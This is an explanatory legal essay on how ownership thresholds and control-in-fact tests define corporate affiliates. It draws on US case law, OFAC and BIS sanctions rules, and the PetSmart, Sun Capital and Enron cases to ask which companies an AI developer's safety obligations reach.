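# Ownership Thresholds and Control-in-Fact Tests for Deciding Which Affiliates an AI Safety Obligation Covers

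## What an affiliate is, and why the definition matters for AI safety obligations

An affiliate is a company or person tied to another company by ownership or control closely enough that a rule or contract treats the two together. Banking, securities, sanctions and government-contracting rules each define the term differently. The term now also appears in laws and agreements that place safety obligations on AI developers, the companies that train large AI models. Such an obligation might require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, publish its safety procedures, or report serious incidents.

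An AI safety obligation applies to a named company or to any company that fits a description. Model development can move between companies more easily than the obligation can. If a developer must test its models and development passes to a company with a different name and different owners, the duty may follow only if the second company counts as an affiliate of the first.

### Separate legal persons

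The law treats a company as a separate person from its shareholders. The company owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. The U.S. Supreme Court called this separation a basic tenet of American corporate law in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). A company that owns all the shares of another does not for that reason own the other's assets, still less the companies further down the chain. Courts sometimes disregard the separation, or "pierce the corporate veil", but the Court described this as a rare exception for fraud and similar circumstances, which judges usually decide case by case.

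A contract likewise imposes duties only on the parties who made it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued a restaurant company that had dismissed an employee after a seizure. The company's employees had all agreed to take such disputes to arbitration, and the company tried to hold the agency to that agreement. The Supreme Court refused because, as the State Bar of Michigan quotes it, "a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

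A legislature can bind whomever it names, but affiliation alone does not transfer rights or duties from one organisation to another. Congress limited certain HIV/AIDS funding to organisations with a policy against prostitution and sex trafficking. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that this condition violated the free speech of American organisations. Those organisations then sought the same protection for their foreign affiliates, but the Court ruled against them in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). It reasoned that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the US Constitution and that, under corporate law, the affiliates were separate legal units with their own rights and obligations. The condition could therefore apply to a foreign affiliate but not to the American organisation with the same name and logo.

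Even full control of a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable for what the subsidiary does. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned when a parent is liable for a subsidiary's pollution under CERCLA, the federal hazardous-waste law. Some appeal courts had held parents directly liable for general involvement in the subsidiary's business, even if they had no part in the pollution itself (Hopkins, *United States v. Bestfoods*, 1999). The Supreme Court rejected that approach. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) summarizes the decision as treating electing directors, adopting by-laws and taking part in the subsidiary's affairs in the normal course as ordinary acts of ownership, which are not enough for liability. Unless a court pierced the corporate veil, a parent was liable only if it had operated the polluting facility itself.

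The wording of an obligation therefore decides which affiliates it covers, and even broad wording may miss some. In 1920 five large meatpackers, including Armour, settled a monopoly case by accepting a court order called a consent decree. It barred Armour from "directly or indirectly" dealing in a long list of groceries and from owning any interest in a firm that did. Half a century later Greyhound, a transport company whose subsidiaries ran restaurants and workplace canteens, bought a majority of Armour's shares. The government argued that this combined meatpacking with retail food just as if Armour had bought the restaurants. In *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the purchase did not in itself breach the decree. The decree covered Armour's own conduct and the firms in which it held an interest, but the parties had written nothing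 about a parent company. The government would have had a much better argument if the decree had extended its limits on Armour's controlling shareholders to their "successors and assigns", meaning those who later took over their shares.

*Armour* matters most for negotiated commitments. The Court treated the decree as a bargain and took its scope from its own text, though it conceded that the government's argument from purpose would have had great force before a court writing the original order. A judge interpreting a statute has more room to consider what the legislature wanted. A court would probably apply the stricter, text-based reading to a safety commitment in a contract or settlement.

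Courts and lawmakers can also treat separate companies as one for a particular purpose. A conspiracy needs two parties, and in *Copperweld* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, so they cannot conspire with each other. A definition of "affiliate" sets out in advance which links make two legal persons count together under a given rule, and leaves them separate for everything else.

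### Ownership, votes and control

A parent is a company that controls another company, called its subsidiary. The simplest way to control a company is to hold more than half of its votes. An owner with less than half has a minority stake. A joint venture is a company or partnership that two or more otherwise separate businesses own for a shared purpose. Two companies are under common control when the same person or company controls both.

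Holders of a company's voting shares elect its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Non-voting shares give their holder a claim on the company's profits and value but no vote in electing the board. An owner's voting interest is its share of the votes, and its total equity is its share of all equity, voting and non-voting combined.

The two figures can point to different owners. Suppose a company called Birch has issued 100 shares of equal value, 60 with a vote and 40 without. Two other companies, Alder and Cedar, together hold all 100.

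| Owner | Voting shares | Non-voting shares | Voting interest | Total equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 15 | 40 | 25% | 55% |
| Cedar | 45 | 0 | 75% | 45% |

Suppose Alder owns most of Birch's equity, but Cedar holds most of the votes and elects Birch's board. A rule that covers "any owner of more than half of Birch" applies to Alder if the drafter meant total equity and to Cedar if the drafter meant votes.

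Contracts can change the balance of control again. Alder might have bargained for the right to appoint one of Birch's five directors, which would give it information and a voice in discussion but not enough votes to carry a board decision. Alder might also hold a veto right, the power to block a decision but not to make it alone. A veto over the sale of the whole company mainly protects Alder's investment. But if Birch develops AI models and needs Alder's consent to its annual budget or to each new release, Alder takes part in running the business even though it holds only a quarter of the votes.

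The power of a minority stake also depends on who holds the other shares. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Armour* remarked that 49 percent of a company's common stock would amount to control in practice in all but the most unusual cases. The other 51 percent is often spread among many small holders who do not vote together. Alder's 15 votes give it little power while Cedar holds 45, but if hundreds of unconnected investors held those 45, Alder would probably have the largest single block and a good chance of choosing the board.

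### Three uses of an affiliate definition

Rules use the word "affiliate" to measure combined size, extend a duty, or forbid dealings with someone. A definition that works well for one purpose can work badly for another.

When a rule applies only above a certain size, lawmakers need a way to stop a business from avoiding it by splitting into smaller pieces. For political donations, the California Legislature's *2019 California Code* (2019) requires a person who directs the contributions of several entities to count them together with his or her own, and it also links entities through ownership of more than 50 percent. Rules for AI developers often measure size by revenue. The California Assembly's analysis of the state's frontier AI bill describes a light-touch measure for developers of the most powerful and expensive models. In the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill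 No. 53* (2025), the heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliates, which the law defines by control. This total determines whether the developer is large enough for those duties, but it does not by itself place any duty on the affiliates whose revenue was counted.

A statute might extend a safety duty to affiliates by requiring "a developer and its affiliates" to test models before release, which puts the duty on every company in the group. An agreement cannot bind companies that have not signed it, so the developer promises that its affiliates will comply. That promise gives little assurance about an affiliate the developer cannot direct. If the definition included every company in which the developer holds a modest stake, the developer would be answerable for the conduct of businesses that are free to ignore its instructions.

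The third use is to forbid dealings. The federal rules on *Governmentwide Debarment and Suspension (Nonprocurement)* let agencies exclude a person from grants and similar transactions, and an exclusion would achieve little if the same person could return under another company's name. The version for the African Development Foundation, a US grant-making agency, sets no ownership percentage in its definition, which appears in the eCFR as *§ 1508.905 Affiliate*. Two persons are affiliates if one controls or has the power to control the other, or if a third has that power over both. The signs of control include overlapping management or ownership, family members with the same interests, shared facilities and equipment, and common use of employees. Another sign is that a business was organised after the exclusion and has the same or similar management, ownership or principal employees as the excluded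 person.

A government agency can investigate facts such as shared staff or promises in a shareholders' agreement, but a private company that must refuse to deal with someone's affiliates usually cannot see them. For that company, a percentage of shares is a far more usable test, if it can find out the percentage.

### Two families of test

A company meets an ownership threshold when a given owner holds a stated percentage of it, whatever power that owner has in practice. The advantage is that two lawyers with the same list of shareholders should reach the same answer, before a deal closes and without asking how the owners behave. The drafter must still decide whether to measure votes or total equity, whether to count stakes held through intermediate companies, and whether to add together the stakes of several owners (aggregation). The test's precision is also a weakness, because anyone who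 knows the threshold can arrange to stay just below it.

Under a control-in-fact test, a regulator or court looks for whoever has the power to direct the company, by shares, contract or any other means. The test can cover an owner with few votes but strong contractual rights, and can leave out a large investor with no say. It is harder than an ownership threshold to evade by moving a few shares between holders, but also harder to apply, because the answer depends on agreements that may be confidential, on how the other owners vote, and sometimes on past conduct. Companies may not know whether they count as affiliates until an authority has decided.

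*Dole Food* shows how differently an ownership test and a control test can treat the same facts. Farm workers from Central and South America had sued over exposure to a pesticide. Two Israeli chemical companies, Dead Sea Bromine and Bromine Compounds, wanted to move the case from state to federal court, a right US law gives to companies in majority foreign-state ownership. In the mid-1980s Israel had owned all of one company, which held a majority of a second, which held a majority of Dead Sea Bromine, which held a majority of Bromine Compounds. The two companies also argued that Israel had exercised considerable control over them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments because Congress had written a test of majority share ownership, Israel itself held no shares in either company, and control could not substitute for share ownership. The Court observed that where Congress wanted chains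 of companies to count, it had used phrases such as "directly or indirectly". The Court also measured ownership when the plaintiffs filed suit, and by then Israel's connection with the companies had ended.

The Court also declined to read into the statute a control test that would require an inquiry into past dealings in every case. In the HIV/AIDS funding case, the organisations proposed to protect only those foreign affiliates that the public closely identified with them, and the U.S. Supreme Court objected by asking "how closely identified is close enough?" This objection is weaker against a control test, because regulators have had decades to work out what the power to direct a company consists of, while there is no natural place to draw the line with names and logos.

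Many definitions mix the two approaches. The US arms-export rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.37 Foreign ownership and foreign control* (2013), defined foreign ownership as more than half of a firm's voting securities and foreign control as the ability to direct its general policies or daily operations. The same rules define an affiliate by control and add a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that stands unless the party concerned disproves it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.66*, an owner with 25 percent of the votes is presumed to have control if nobody else controls as much or more. Alder, with exactly 25 percent of Birch's votes, would not be presumed to control Birch because Cedar has 75 percent.

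### Three routes out of an obligation

A developer may have a duty to test its models before release. The main resources behind a model are its weights (the numerical values it acquires in training, which anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run), the researchers who know how to improve it, and the computing power for training. All of these can move to another company, often for ordinary commercial reasons such as sharing the cost of data centres. Whether the duty then covers that company depends on its tie to the developer and on the test the drafter chose for defining an affiliate.

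A developer may hand work on a model to a separate business in which it owns a minority stake. This partner might license the weights from the developer, train the next version and release it under its own name. A majority-ownership threshold would not cover the partner. A control-in-fact test might, if the partner depends on the developer for technology or computing power and has agreed to follow its decisions in return. If the partner's other owners control it, the developer may have no way to make it test anything.

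In a joint venture, the developer and one or more other businesses contribute staff, money and technology to a company they own together. Each owner may be able to block important decisions without being able to make them alone. An authority that looks for a single controller may then find none, even though the developer's own researchers are doing the work. Under an ownership threshold, the venture could be an affiliate of every owner or of none, depending on the percentage chosen.

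The developer's founders, investors or staff may instead form a new company after the obligation takes effect, and the developer may own no part of it. If the same people control both companies, a definition that includes common control can still treat them as affiliates. If the researchers leave and raise money from new investors, the companies may have no link through ownership or control. In that case, only a definition that also counts shared managers and principal employees, as the debarment rules do, could cover the new company.

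## Ownership thresholds and how they are counted

Two US government agencies use a 50 percent ownership threshold to stop companies on their restricted lists from trading through unlisted affiliates. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers economic sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology.

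### The OFAC 50 Percent Rule

OFAC's main list names people and companies whose property it has "blocked". Americans must freeze any of that property they hold and may not deal with its owners without permission. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends the block to any entity in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. This applies even if the entity is not on the list, so an American bank has to find out who owns its customers.

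OFAC adds up the stakes of all blocked owners before it applies the 50 percent threshold. If one blocked person owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 20 percent, the company is blocked, even if the two owners have no connection with each other. Until August 2014, according to the law firm White & Case, OFAC informally advised that a company stayed outside the rule if several blocked owners together held half of it but each held less than half. When OFAC changed its position that month, a company like the one in this example became blocked without any change in its ownership.

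If an AI safety rule adds owners' stakes together, as sanctions law does, its drafter has to decide whose stakes count. In sanctions law, the list of blocked persons determines this. A safety obligation may name only the developer, whose founders, directors and investors can hold shares in a partner company in their own names. If the developer owns 30 percent of the partner and the developer's founder personally owns 20 percent, the total reaches 50 percent only if the definition includes the founder's shares.

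### The Affiliates Rule for export controls

BIS keeps the Entity List, which names organisations it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them many or all of the items under US export controls, depending on the listing. Until 2025 the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not a "legally distinct" subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS explained when it announced a change (Federal Register, 2025) that listed companies could create new foreign companies to evade the restrictions, and that it often had to add affiliates to the list through further rules.

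The new regulation, known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically applies the Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed entities together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. BIS applied the same test to its list of military end users and to some of the people and companies under OFAC sanctions. It chose 50 percent partly because exporters already used that figure to comply with OFAC's rule, though it invited comments on a lower threshold. The rule does not cover US companies, even those owned by listed entities.

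Listed owners may face different restrictions. In one of BIS's examples, Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 percent. BIS presumes that it will deny licences for exports to A but decides case by case for B. Exports to C fall under A's stricter terms, and would even if the two stakes were swapped. If two AI developers with different safety obligations owned a partner together, the drafter would likewise have to specify which obligations the partner takes on. Under BIS's approach, it would take on the stricter ones.

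The Affiliates Rule also added Red Flag 29 to the warning signs, or red flags, in BIS's guidance to exporters, to address ownership stakes whose size nobody outside the company knows. An exporter who knows that a listed entity owns part of a foreign customer must find out how much. If the exporter cannot, it must obtain a licence unless an exception applies. Liability is strict, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing that a listed entity owned the customer.

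The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and was published in the Federal Register the next day (90 Fed. Reg. 47201). It was in force for six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended all the rule's changes from November 10, 2025, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025, 90 Fed. Reg. 50857). On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in a notice that the National Law Review cites as 91 Fed. Reg. 70789.

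The law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor substantively revised the rule, which will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. Lawyers disagree about what applies in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues, but this is hard to reconcile with the suspension, which covers every change the rule made, including Red Flag 29. OFAC's own rule remains in force throughout. The suspension is weak evidence about the merits of a 50 percent threshold, because the two governments traded it for a concession on minerals and exporters had only six weeks' experience of the rule.

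### Chains of ownership

Both rules cover indirect ownership, so they need a way to count stakes held through other companies. Suppose a listed company, L, owns 50 percent of X, and X owns 50 percent of Y. Unconnected investors hold the rest of both companies. The Affiliates Rule works down the chain one company at a time:

1. L owns 50 percent of X. That meets the threshold, so the restrictions on L now apply to X.
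2. X is now a restricted company, so its whole stake in Y counts. X owns 50 percent of Y, which meets the threshold again, and the restrictions apply to Y.

A different method, often called look-through, multiplies the percentages along the chain. L's look-through share of Y is 0.50 × 0.50, or 25 percent, which is well below the threshold. If Y owned half of a fourth company, L's look-through share of that company would be 12.5 percent, but the step-by-step method would still cover it. BIS's example continues in the same way, with Company C owning 50 percent of Company D and the restrictions on C extending to D.

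The step-by-step method is not always broader, because if the stake held in a company in the chain falls short of the threshold, none of that company's stakes in other companies are counted.

| Structure | L's look-through share of Y | Step-by-step share of Y | Meets a 50 percent threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L owns 50% of X, which owns 50% of Y | 25% | 50% | Step by step only |
| L owns 49% of X, which owns all of Y | 49% | 0% | Neither |
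| L owns 40% of X, which owns 70% of Y; L owns the other 30% of Y directly | 58% | 30% | Look-through only |

Look-through measures how much of Y's value ultimately belongs to L. The step-by-step method comes closer to measuring power, because an owner that can direct X can use all of X's votes in Y. It is still an approximation, since an owner with exactly half of X's votes may be able to block X's decisions but not make them.

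An AI developer could likewise own half of a holding company that owns half of a research company. A definition that covers companies the developer owns "directly or indirectly" includes ownership through such a chain but does not say how to calculate it, so the drafter should specify the method. If the definition does not mention indirect ownership, a court may refuse to count it, as the Supreme Court did in *Dole Food*, even though Israel's former holdings would have met the threshold under the step-by-step method.

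### Wording that changes the result

OFAC and BIS set the threshold at "50 percent or more". The California rule on political donations and the arms-export definition of foreign ownership use "more than 50 percent" or its equivalent. The difference matters most for a joint venture that two companies own equally, which is an affiliate of both owners under "50 percent or more" but of neither under "more than 50 percent".

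BIS knew its wording would affect joint ventures. The Federal Register notice included a temporary licence, lasting about two months, for exports to affiliates that were joint ventures with an unlisted company based in the United States or certain other countries. The licence covered exports to most countries.

The drafter also has to choose whether to measure ownership by votes or by value. OFAC's guidance refers to "a 50 percent or greater interest" without specifying either, and the main provision of the Affiliates Rule uses only the word "owned". The choice makes no difference for a company with one class of shares, but in a company like Birch, where Alder held most of the equity and Cedar most of the votes, it determines which owner the rule covers. A definition can use both measures by applying when either one reaches the threshold.

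Options and convertible securities complicate the count further. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at an agreed price, and a convertible loan or share can turn into ordinary shares. Suppose a partner company has issued 100 ordinary shares, and a developer holds 40 of them. The developer also has a right to 30 new shares, and the partner's employees have options on another 30.

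| What the definition counts | Calculation | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Issued shares only | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Issued shares plus the developer's own rights | 70 ÷ 130 | 53.8% |
| Issued shares plus everyone's rights | 70 ÷ 160 | 43.8% |

Only the middle method puts the developer above 50 percent. It is also the most useful for a safety rule, because it measures the stake the developer could obtain by its own decision. OFAC's guidance treats future and contingent interests as property that sanctions can block, but it gives no formula for counting them towards the 50 percent threshold.

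Whether a partner is covered can also depend on when ownership is measured. If a developer owns 50 of a partner's 100 shares and the partner sells 25 new shares to another investor, the developer's stake falls from 50 to 40 percent, although the developer has sold nothing. A safety rule could measure ownership when the partner receives the model weights, begins training or releases a model. A rule that measures ownership only at release would let a partner leave coverage by selling new shares during training.

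### Control without ownership

The Affiliates Rule depends on ownership alone. According to the National Law Review, it does not automatically cover a company that listed parties control through board seats or management rights if they own less than half of it. BIS treats overlapping board members and large minority stakes as warning signs that call for further checks. OFAC's rule has the same limit, though its 2014 guidance gives Cuba and Sudan as examples of sanctions programmes that cover a broader group of companies.

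Under OFAC's rule, a blocked person can therefore run a company that is not blocked. Americans may deal with the company but generally not with the person. For example, OFAC explains in published guidance that an American may not enter into a contract that a blocked executive signs for an unblocked company, because that would involve dealing with the executive.

Both rules also run downwards, from an owner to the companies it owns. If an unlisted parent owns a listed company and a second subsidiary, the Affiliates Rule does not extend the restrictions to the parent or the second subsidiary, and BIS only advises exporters to take extra care with parents. An AI safety rule built this way would cover the developer and its subsidiaries, but not its parent or a sister company. The parent could move research staff from the developer to the sister company without changing any ownership percentage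 the rule counts.

OFAC and BIS can correct these omissions because they control the lists. OFAC warns that it may later designate a company that a blocked person controls by other means. A BIS-led committee can add an affiliate below 50 percent to the Entity List if it finds specific evidence of risk. It can also exempt an affiliate above the threshold that poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. A safety statute could give a regulator similar powers over named AI companies. The parties to a private contract would have to negotiate an amendment, which the developer might refuse.

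A threshold borrowed from sanctions law may also be too broad for a safety duty. Sanctions and export controls bar others from dealing with an affiliate, or require them to get a licence first, so they don't depend on the owner being able to give the affiliate orders. A developer that promises safety testing by every company in which it owns 50 percent or more must be able to give those orders. In an equally owned joint venture, it may be able to stop a release but not to make the other owner pay for tests. The obligation could instead require the developer to withhold its weights and computing power until the venture agrees to test, which the developer can do without a majority.

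### The argument for a numerical threshold

The main economic argument for such tests comes from Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished laws by when they receive their content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency fills in a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. An ownership threshold is a rule in this sense, and a broadly worded control-in-fact test is closer to a standard. Applied to affiliates, his argument has three premises:

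1. The parties can find out cheaply, before they act, whether the threshold covers them. Their conduct is then more likely to follow the law.
2. Courts, regulators and business partners can check the answer cheaply.
3. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, but lawmakers pay that cost once and the savings recur every time someone applies it.

If all three premises hold, a rule is better than a standard for situations that arise often and resemble one another. To write the third premise as an inequality, let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the cost of deciding one case under the standard, *r* the cost of deciding it under the rule, and *n* the number of cases. The rule saves money when *n*(*s* − *r*) > *F*. If the rule costs an extra $450,000 to write and saves $45,000 per case, it breaks even at ten cases.

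Sanctions and export controls fit the third premise well. BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to add only about 245 licence applications a year, but exporters have to check ownership in far more transactions. BIS copied OFAC's test, which saved exporters some of the work of learning a new one.

AI developers can usually tell in advance whether a partner falls within an ownership threshold. A developer knows what shares it holds in the partner and can calculate its percentage before signing a deal, provided that the definition settles how to count options and indirect stakes. It may know less about its investors' holdings, which matters if the rule adds those to the developer's own. Developers that know the result in advance can also avoid the threshold more easily.

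It is much less certain that a threshold will be easy to check. Many AI companies are private, and outsiders cannot inspect a private company's share register or option agreements. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that its rule would take more time and resources to apply when a listed entity is privately held and little ownership information is public. Researchers, journalists and customers would have the same difficulty with a privately held AI company. A regulator with the power to demand the register could check a percentage quickly, so an AI safety law that uses a threshold should grant that power. The law could also adapt the idea behind Red Flag 29 into a rebuttable presumption that a partner is an affiliate until the developer produces the records, which would place the burden on the party best able to get the information.

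The savings from repeated use are small when a rule applies to only a few developers. Suppose five developers each have four partners whose status is in doubt. With the invented costs above, the rule would save 20 × $45,000 = $900,000 in decisions, or $450,000 after the cost of writing it. Lawmakers could reduce the writing cost by copying an existing threshold. But the inequality leaves out the harm from wrong answers, which could be far larger than the savings if the threshold misses a company that trains a dangerous model without testing it. With only twenty cases, a regulator could study the contracts and voting arrangements in each.

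Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can be detailed and still be fixed in advance. His argument therefore supports telling developers beforehand which links count, but it does not show that share ownership should be the only one. A definition could cover every company in which the developer owns 50 percent or more and also list contractual rights that bring in companies below that level. The developer would still know before signing a contract whether it would bring the other company in, though a regulator would have to read the contracts as well as the share register.

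## How companies have stayed outside ownership thresholds

In four well-documented cases, companies stayed outside an ownership threshold or claimed to. The thresholds were 100 percent ownership of a subsidiary for a loan guarantee to cover it, 80 percent for pension debts, 3 percent for keeping an entity off a company's balance sheet, and 20 percent for foreign ownership of an app.

The four cases show that companies can arrange their ownership to stay outside a threshold, but not how often they do. All four drew attention because of a lawsuit, a bankruptcy or a political dispute, and a structure that nobody challenges may leave no public record. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher would need ownership figures for many companies near the same threshold. If the threshold were 50 percent, many stakes at 49 percent and very few at 51 would suggest that companies were deliberately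 staying below it.

A stake just below a threshold is also weak evidence of evasion on its own. The owner may have wanted a smaller stake for business reasons, and lawmakers sometimes set a threshold because they want owners to reduce their stakes to that level.

### PetSmart and Chewy

PetSmart, an American pet-shop chain, owned all of Chewy, an online pet-supplies retailer. Chewy had guaranteed PetSmart's debts, so the lenders could claim payment from Chewy if PetSmart failed to pay. They also held liens, or legal claims, on Chewy's assets. But JD Supra explains that under PetSmart's loan and bond agreements, a subsidiary's guarantee and the liens on its assets ended automatically if it stopped being wholly owned, so the ownership threshold was 100 percent.

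SFNet's *Surprise! Where Did My Collateral Go (Again)?* draws on the later court complaint to describe two transfers that PetSmart made on June 1, 2018. PetSmart distributed 20 percent of Chewy's shares to its parent, Argos Holdings, which passed them to the company above it the same day. PetSmart put another 16.5 percent into a subsidiary it had created two days earlier. It designated this company an "unrestricted subsidiary", meaning one exempt from most of the limits in a loan agreement.

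| Holder of Chewy's shares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PetSmart directly | 100% | 63.5% |
| PetSmart's new unrestricted subsidiary | 0% | 16.5% |
| The company above Argos | 0% | 20% |

The 20 percent dividend ended Chewy's guarantee and the liens, according to Reorg (2020). Control of Chewy hardly changed, because PetSmart still held 80 percent, including the shares held by its new subsidiary, and the private equity firm BC Partners still controlled PetSmart through Argos. A 50 percent threshold or a test of common control would have kept Chewy covered.

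The lenders had a separate protection, a limit on how much value PetSmart could transfer to its owners. King & Spalding's *How did they do it Petsmart* reports that PetSmart relied on an allowance of up to $1 billion, based on money its owners had put in earlier, and valued Chewy at $4.54 billion. At that valuation, the one-fifth stake was worth about $908 million, which was within the allowance, but it would have exceeded the allowance at any valuation above $5 billion. The limit restricted only the size of the dividend, however. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the release clause required only that Chewy cease to be wholly owned, so on that wording a dividend of a single share would also have ended the guarantee.

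Citibank, the agent for some of the lenders, refused to approve the transfers, and PetSmart sued it, according to ABI's *PetSmart Sues Citibank in Escalating Battle With Lenders*. Wilmington Trust then took over the lenders' side of the case and countersued. It claimed that the transfers broke the debt agreements and that BC Partners had carved out Chewy shares for itself while the pet shops struggled, according to ABI's *PetSmart Lenders’ Agent Countersues Company*. A 2019 opinion from the Southern District of New York, *Argos Holdings Inc. and PetSmart Inc. v. Wilmington National Association*, addressed whether PetSmart could withhold documents as privileged but did not settle whether the transfers were valid. By late 2020 PetSmart was arranging new debt and planned to distribute its remaining Chewy shares, after which Chewy would no longer be its subsidiary.

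PetSmart described the transfers as part of its efforts to manage its capital structure. The timing shows that PetSmart prepared carefully, but not which benefit it wanted most. The owners received shares worth about $908 million, which would have been attractive even if the guarantee had stayed in place.

Lenders responded by changing their contracts. CreditGPT's *Chewy blockers and guarantor releases* describes a "Chewy blocker" as wording that keeps a guarantee in force when a share transfer only changes the subsidiary's status. The clause addresses a problem that restrictions on moving assets do not cover, because the lenders lost their claim on Chewy's business even though the business stayed where it was.

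An AI safety agreement limited to a developer's "wholly owned subsidiaries" would have the same defect. The developer could end its research subsidiary's duty to test models by giving employees a few of the subsidiary's shares. The agreement could instead provide that a subsidiary covered at signing stays covered as long as the developer, or anyone who controls the developer, controls the subsidiary.

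### Sun Capital and the 80 percent line

Many American unions have pension plans that several employers fund together. An employer that leaves one may owe withdrawal liability, a share of the benefits the plan has promised but cannot yet pay for. A 1980 federal law makes all "trades or businesses" under common control with the employer liable for the whole debt, as Greenberg Traurig's *First Circuit Concludes That Two Private Equity Funds Were Not Liable* explains. A parent company meets the common-control test if it owns at least 80 percent of the employer.

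Scott Brass, Inc. owed about $4.5 million to the New England Teamsters pension fund when it withdrew from the plan, and it was bankrupt. Two investment funds that the private equity firm Sun Capital had set up owned all of Scott Brass through a holding company. Proskauer gives the split as 70 percent for Sun Fund IV and 30 percent for Sun Fund III, which put both funds below the 80 percent threshold.

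The pension fund sought the money from the two investment funds, which asked a court to declare that they owed nothing because they were passive investors. The outcome depended on whether the funds were trades or businesses and whether the law should count their stakes together.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Massachusetts and nearby states, ruled partly against the funds, according to Justia's summary of *Sun Capital Partners III, LP v. New England Teamsters* (2013). On the first point, it held that at least one of the funds was a trade or business. It sent the remaining questions back to the district court.

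The district judge then found that the two funds had formed a "partnership-in-fact" through their conduct, even though they never signed a partnership agreement. The law could treat this partnership as a single owner of 100 percent of Scott Brass, above the 80 percent threshold. The funds now faced an award of nearly $9.4 million, according to Seyfarth.

In November 2019 the First Circuit reversed that ruling in *Sun Capital Partners III, LP v. New England Teamsters* (2019). It applied the *Luna* test, which comes from a tax case. The test's factors include what the parties agreed, what each contributed and whether they shared control of a business. The court found that the two funds did not meet the test, and it could not conclude that Congress had meant to impose liability on funds in this position.

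The court recognized that either result would hurt someone, according to the text of the opinion on Tax Notes. If investors had to pay such debts, they might stop funding struggling companies with pension obligations, which could leave the plans worse off. If they did not have to pay and the plan failed, the federal pension insurer would probably cover part of the loss, and a worker with 30 years of service would receive at most $12,870 a year.

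The result depended on both how high the threshold was and the lack of a rule for adding stakes together. A majority threshold would have covered Sun Fund IV, which held 70 percent. At 80 percent, neither fund would have been covered unless their stakes were combined. The court could not easily combine them by treating the funds as partners, because under partnership law two investors are partners only if they have joined in a business, and sharing the same private equity manager is not enough.

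Private equity firms also divide purchases between funds to spread risk among different groups of investors, so a split of this kind isn't necessarily a way to avoid pension debts. An aggregation rule that ignored motive would cover splits made for either reason.

The 2019 decision left room for private equity firms to avoid pension withdrawal liability by splitting ownership of a company between funds so that none holds 80 percent. Holland & Knight's *Private Investment Funds Not Liable for Portfolio Company's Pension Withdrawal Liability* (2019) points out that the earlier analysis of trades or businesses still stands, so a single fund with 80 percent or more remains at risk. A firm therefore has a reason to divide its next purchase between two funds.

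The owners of an AI developer could divide ownership of a partner company in the same way. If one manager controlled the developer and also ran two funds that owned 70 and 30 percent of the partner, a safety rule that applied an 80 percent threshold to each owner separately would not cover the partner. The rule could close this gap by adding together all stakes that one person manages or votes. This test would be narrower than OFAC's, which also adds together the stakes of unconnected owners.

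### Enron, Chewco and the 3 percent rule

A parent company's accounts normally include the debts and losses of the companies it controls, a practice called consolidation. Before 2003, US accounting practice exempted many special purpose entities, companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task such as holding a group of assets. These entities had ordinary uses. The Cato Institute traces them partly to securitization in the 1970s, in which a business transfers loans or other income-producing assets to a separate entity, which sells securities to investors.

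*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written for the board of the energy company Enron, describes two conditions under which a company could keep a special-purpose entity off its balance sheet. An independent owner had to invest equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets and keep it at risk, and that owner had to control the entity. An entity with $100 million in assets therefore needed only $3 million of outside equity. The rest could be debt, and the company that benefited from the entity might bear much of the risk.

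From 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension system for California's public employees, were partners in JEDI, a $500 million investment partnership. Because they controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not consolidate it, which kept JEDI's debt out of Enron's accounts. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to leave JEDI and invest in a larger partnership. If CalPERS left, Enron would have to find another partner or bring JEDI's debt into its own accounts.

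Enron helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form Chewco, a partnership that would buy out CalPERS's stake in JEDI. Kopper worked under Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. The arrangement worked only if Chewco was independent of Enron, because otherwise Enron would in effect control both sides of JEDI.

No outside regulator exposed the structure while it was in use. In November 2001 Enron announced that it had accounted wrongly for Chewco and for LJM1, a partnership that Fastow had created and managed. The corrections added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt in each year from 1997 to 2000. They also reduced its reported 1999 net income of $893 million by $248 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the announcement.

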